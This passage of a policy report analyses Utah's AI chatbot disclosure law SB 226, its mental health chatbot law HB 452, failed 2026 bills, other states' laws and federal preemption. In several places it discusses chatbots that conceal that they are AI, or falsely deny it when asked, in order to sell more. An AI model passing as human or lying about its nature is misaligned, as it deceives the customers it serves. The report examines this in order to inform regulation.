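Lawyers and policy analysts mostly approved of SB 226. Davis Polk thought its risk-based approach and safe harbor set "helpful precedents" for other states considering chatbot bills. It added that Utah's support for innovation eased the fear of stifling a young industry, a fear that had contributed to vetoes of AI bills in California and Virginia. The Future of Privacy Forum saw the law as targeted regulation that might influence legislators elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine was less enthusiastic and described Utah's laws as additions to a "growing patchwork". National Law Review's *Understanding the Utah AI Act and Newly Effective Amendments* (2025) warned that companies based outside Utah also need to know the rules. Law firms write mainly for the businesses that have to comply, so their approval is weak evidence that the law serves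 customers.

Some of these summaries could also mislead a business. Davis Polk and Gluck's chart both describe an interaction as high-risk only if it collects sensitive information and also gives significant advice, but the statute joins the two with "or". On their reading, a therapist's intake bot that records symptoms but gives no advice would not need an up-front notice. Under the statute, it does. The Future of Privacy Forum also wrote that the safe harbor requires a disclosure at the start "or" throughout, but the statute requires both.

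### Will customers ask?

The on-request duty doesn't help people who don't suspect they are talking to an AI, because they won't ask, and more people will be in that position as chatbots become harder to tell from humans. Defenders of SB 226 can reply that blanket notices burden harmless uses, such as booking a haircut, and that the safe harbor gives businesses a reason to disclose without being asked.

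An older field experiment mostly supports the objection. Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot. Disclosure before the conversation reduced purchases by about 80%.

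These customers evidently cared whether they were talking to a machine. A Utah shop making the same calls with generative AI would have to tell them only if they asked. The safe harbor would give the shop little reason to disclose this unprompted, because it would lose most of its sales in exchange for protection from a fine it could avoid by answering honestly when asked.

The experiment also offers some support for the other side. Customers who knew about the chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it sold as well as good human staff. A notice may therefore put people off an adequate service, though good sales do not necessarily mean good service. The calls were highly structured. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly, so the drop could be much smaller now.

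Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied people who use AI in their own work, which is closer to the position of Utah's licensed professionals. Across 13 experiments, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than people who did not. People whose use was exposed by someone else were trusted even less. These findings give an accountant who expects her clients to find out a reason to tell them first, but they give no such reason to a shop whose customers will probably never find out.

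### Rules and enforcement

The Division does not appear to have used its power to make rules under the disclosure chapter. Utah seems to number its consumer protection rules after the chapters they carry out. Rule R152-78, for example, carries out Chapter 78, the Earned Wage Access Services Act. A rule under the disclosure chapter would therefore probably be numbered R152-75 or R152-77. Neither number appears in the list of Utah rules kept by PRIA, a policy-tracking site, but the list is unofficial, so this is only modest evidence.

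No publicly known case is mainly about the disclosure duties either. The Division's director, Katie Hass, sounded ready to enforce the no-defense rule when she told KSL in 2025 that "'The chatbot did it,' is not going to be an excuse". But breaches of the on-request duty are hard to detect, because a customer who asks whether they are talking to an AI and believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

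On June 30, 2025, less than two months after SB 226 took effect, the Division and the attorney general sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, in state court, partly over its AI chatbot, My AI. Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) accuses the company of violating the Consumer Sales Practices Act. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the state alleges that Snap designed its app to addict children and that it facilitates drug sales and sextortion. Few users could mistake a chatbot called My AI for a person, and telling children that it is a machine would do little about the harms the state describes.

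### HB 452 and mental health chatbots

Utah had already begun to regulate particular kinds of AI. HB 452, which took effect on the same day as SB 226, covers mental health chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum credits the Office with helping to shape the bill through meetings with stakeholders and the agreement with ElizaChat.

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. It applies only if the supplier also presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. It excludes scripted meditations and tools that only match people with a human therapist. A general assistant that someone uses to talk about depression is harder to classify,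 because a reasonable person might believe it can help even if its maker never advertised it for that purpose.

The disclosure rules are stricter than SB 226's. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user can access its features, and again at the start of any interaction if the user has been away for more than seven days. It must also do so whenever the user asks or "otherwise prompts" it about whether it is AI, even if the question is not clear and unambiguous.

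Suppliers have these duties whether or not a licensed professional is involved. HB 452 therefore partly closes the gap SB 226 left for products sold directly to consumers. Buyers of a therapy app get an up-front notice, though buyers of a health wearable may not.

HB 452 also bans the sale of users' messages and identifiable health information, much as the Office had proposed in its 2024 report. A supplier may share health information with a contractor that it needs to run the chatbot, if both follow federal health privacy rules. The exception doesn't mention other messages, so read literally, it would let a supplier send its cloud provider a user's message about panic attacks but not one unrelated to health. A court would probably avoid that result.

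The supplier must label advertisements in the chat and disclose any sponsorship. It can't use what a user types to choose which products to advertise. If a user mentions that she can't sleep, the chatbot can't respond with a mattress advertisement, but it can recommend a particular licensed therapist.

The fines are the same as SB 226's. HB 452 also offers a defense to suppliers that document how they built the chatbot and follow a written safety policy, which must provide for testing and the involvement of licensed therapists. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this as a defense against violations of the chatbot rules. But Gluck's chart places it in Title 58, which governs licensed occupations, and not in the chatbot chapter, so it may well be meant instead as a defense against the accusation that the chatbot is practicing therapy without a license.

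### The failed bills of 2026

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked in sales at Google, sponsored two broader AI bills in 2026. Neither became law.

HB 438, which Cullimore sponsored in the Senate, concerned companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. The last version published by the Utah Legislature, dated March 5, would have required operators to prevent their chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm and to direct users who expressed such thoughts to crisis services. Operators would also have had to notify minors at least every three hours that they were talking to an AI and should take a break. News From The States reported that an earlier version required hourly reminders. Parents would have been able to set time limits or block access.

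The last version required no AI notice for adults. It covered only chatbots presented as primarily useful for companionship or for a social or emotional relationship. That would probably have left out general assistants, even if some users treat them as friends. The ordinary fines matched SB 226's, but the maximum fine for violating an order was $50,000, ten times SB 226's maximum.

The House passed HB 438 68–1 on February 20. The Senate rejected it 12–15 on March 5, with two members absent, according to the Better Utah Institute's vote record. An AI-generated summary on the same page calls the bill "Utah's new Companion Chatbot Safety Act", as if it had passed. PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) reports that Governor Cox named the bill's failure among his frustrations with the session and hoped to get it passed in 2027.

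HB 286 applied to developers of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fell on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI helping with weapons attacks, and to have a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if danger was imminent. Employees could have sued companies that punished them for raising safety concerns. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, hundreds of times the fines for an undisclosed chatbot (Utah Legislature, 2026).

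A House committee backed the bill 8–0 on January 27, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, putting it on hold. A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs issued *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo that called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo went to Cullimore, and that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without suggesting any changes that would satisfy them. The pressure may therefore have begun before the House put the bill on hold.

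The House never voted on passing HB 286. It formally killed the bill on March 6 by striking its enacting clause, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) wrongly reports that the bill died in the Senate. Pluribus News described HB 286 as apparently among the first bills to fail because of the White House campaign against state AI laws, and noted that an AI bill backed by Florida's Republican governor had also stalled.

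The opposition was surprising because HB 286 was partly a child safety bill. The law firm Mintz noted in its *White House AI Policy Update* (2026) that President Trump's executive order on state AI laws had suggested laws protecting children would be spared. Cox told PBS Utah that the White House wanted states to do everything they could to protect kids. The administration may have objected mainly to the duties on developers, but the memo gives no reason for the opposition.

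The legislature was still willing to pass AI laws. KSL's *Utah businesses adapt to AI as lawmakers work on new rules* reported that nine AI-related bills reached the governor in 2026. One of those he signed, HB 276, covers counterfeit intimate images and standards for tracing where digital content came from, according to LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026).

Fiefia may try again from a stronger position. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he is now a senator-elect. Governor Cox has also moved closer to Fiefia's position. In March Cox said he broadly agreed with the federal government on AI, but according to a September headline in the Salt Lake Tribune, he called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which were in HB 286. The headline appears beside *Utah is studying AI in the wild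 today* (Banta, 2026), the newspaper's article on the Office's pilots.

### Other states' disclosure laws

Other states have chosen different triggers for disclosure. The table gives each law as first enacted, except for Utah's disclosure chapter.

| Law | When a business must disclose the AI | Whom it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah disclosure chapter | When a customer clearly asks; at the start of high-risk interactions in regulated occupations | Suppliers; licensed professionals | Fines up to $2,500 per violation |
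| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Before first use, after a week's absence and when asked | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Fines up to $2,500 per violation |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Whenever a consumer interacts with AI, unless it is obvious | Businesses that offer AI meant to interact with consumers | Attorney general, under the state's consumer protection act |
| California SB 1001 (2018) | When the bot would otherwise be used to deceive people about its identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | Anyone using such a bot online | No fine of its own |
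| California SB 243 (2025) | When a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; every three hours for known minors | Operators of companion chatbots | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Maine LD 1727 (2025) | When a reasonable consumer could take the chatbot for a human | Businesses using chatbots in trade | The state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |

If a furniture store's chatbot uses a human first name and writes like a salesperson, Utah doesn't require the store to disclose the AI until a customer clearly asks. In Maine, the store would probably have to disclose it from the start, because a reasonable customer could be misled. Under California's 2018 law, whether the store must disclose it depends on whether the store meant to deceive customers. Maine's rule works best for customers who never think to ask, and it doesn't require disclosure when the chatbot is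 obviously a machine. However, a store has to guess what a reasonable customer would believe unless it labels the chatbot as AI.

Colorado's 2024 act went far beyond disclosure by requiring companies to guard against discrimination by AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court. On May 14, 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. The privacy group EPIC criticized the new law for removing "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The replacement moved Colorado closer to Utah's general approach, but the lawsuits explain the change at least as well as Utah's example does.

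There is little evidence that Utah served as a model for other states. Davis Polk recommended SB 226 as a precedent and named Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois and Massachusetts as states considering chatbot bills. But those bills used Maine's trigger rather than Utah's, requiring disclosure where a reasonable user might mistake the chatbot for a human. A paper from the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board summarizes HB 452 and the Office alongside a stricter Nevada law, so officials in at least one other state had studied Utah. However, the board is not a legislature, and its summary covers HB 452, not SB 226.

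Laws can also resemble each other because the same companies helped write them. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. HB 438's reminder for minors every three hours matches California's, but the match alone doesn't show how Utah's bill came to include it.

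### Federal efforts to override state laws

No federal statute overriding state AI laws had passed by early December 2026, and the administration had relied on executive action. Trump's order of December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order named only Colorado, according to Axios. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

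Even if the FTC is right, its argument seems to apply poorly to Utah's disclosure duties. The proposed statement depends on a conflict between state and federal rules, but a Utah business is unlikely to break any federal rule by truthfully telling a customer she is talking to an AI.

Proposals in Congress have focused on companies that develop AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made one such proposal in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the proposal, warning that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down in court.

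Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, state rules for businesses that deploy AI, and protections for minors. Utah's disclosure chapter should survive because it regulates businesses that use AI with their customers. A company that sells access to its own chatbot is both a developer and a deployer and could argue that the bill shields it, but telling customers they are talking to a machine is not an audit or an incident report, and it is hardly risk transparency in the bill's sense.

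HB 452 should survive for the same reason, and a revived HB 438 could also rely on the exception for minors. HB 286 would be more vulnerable because it requires safety plans and incident reports, which the bill would stop states from requiring. That could still change, since Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, and Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.
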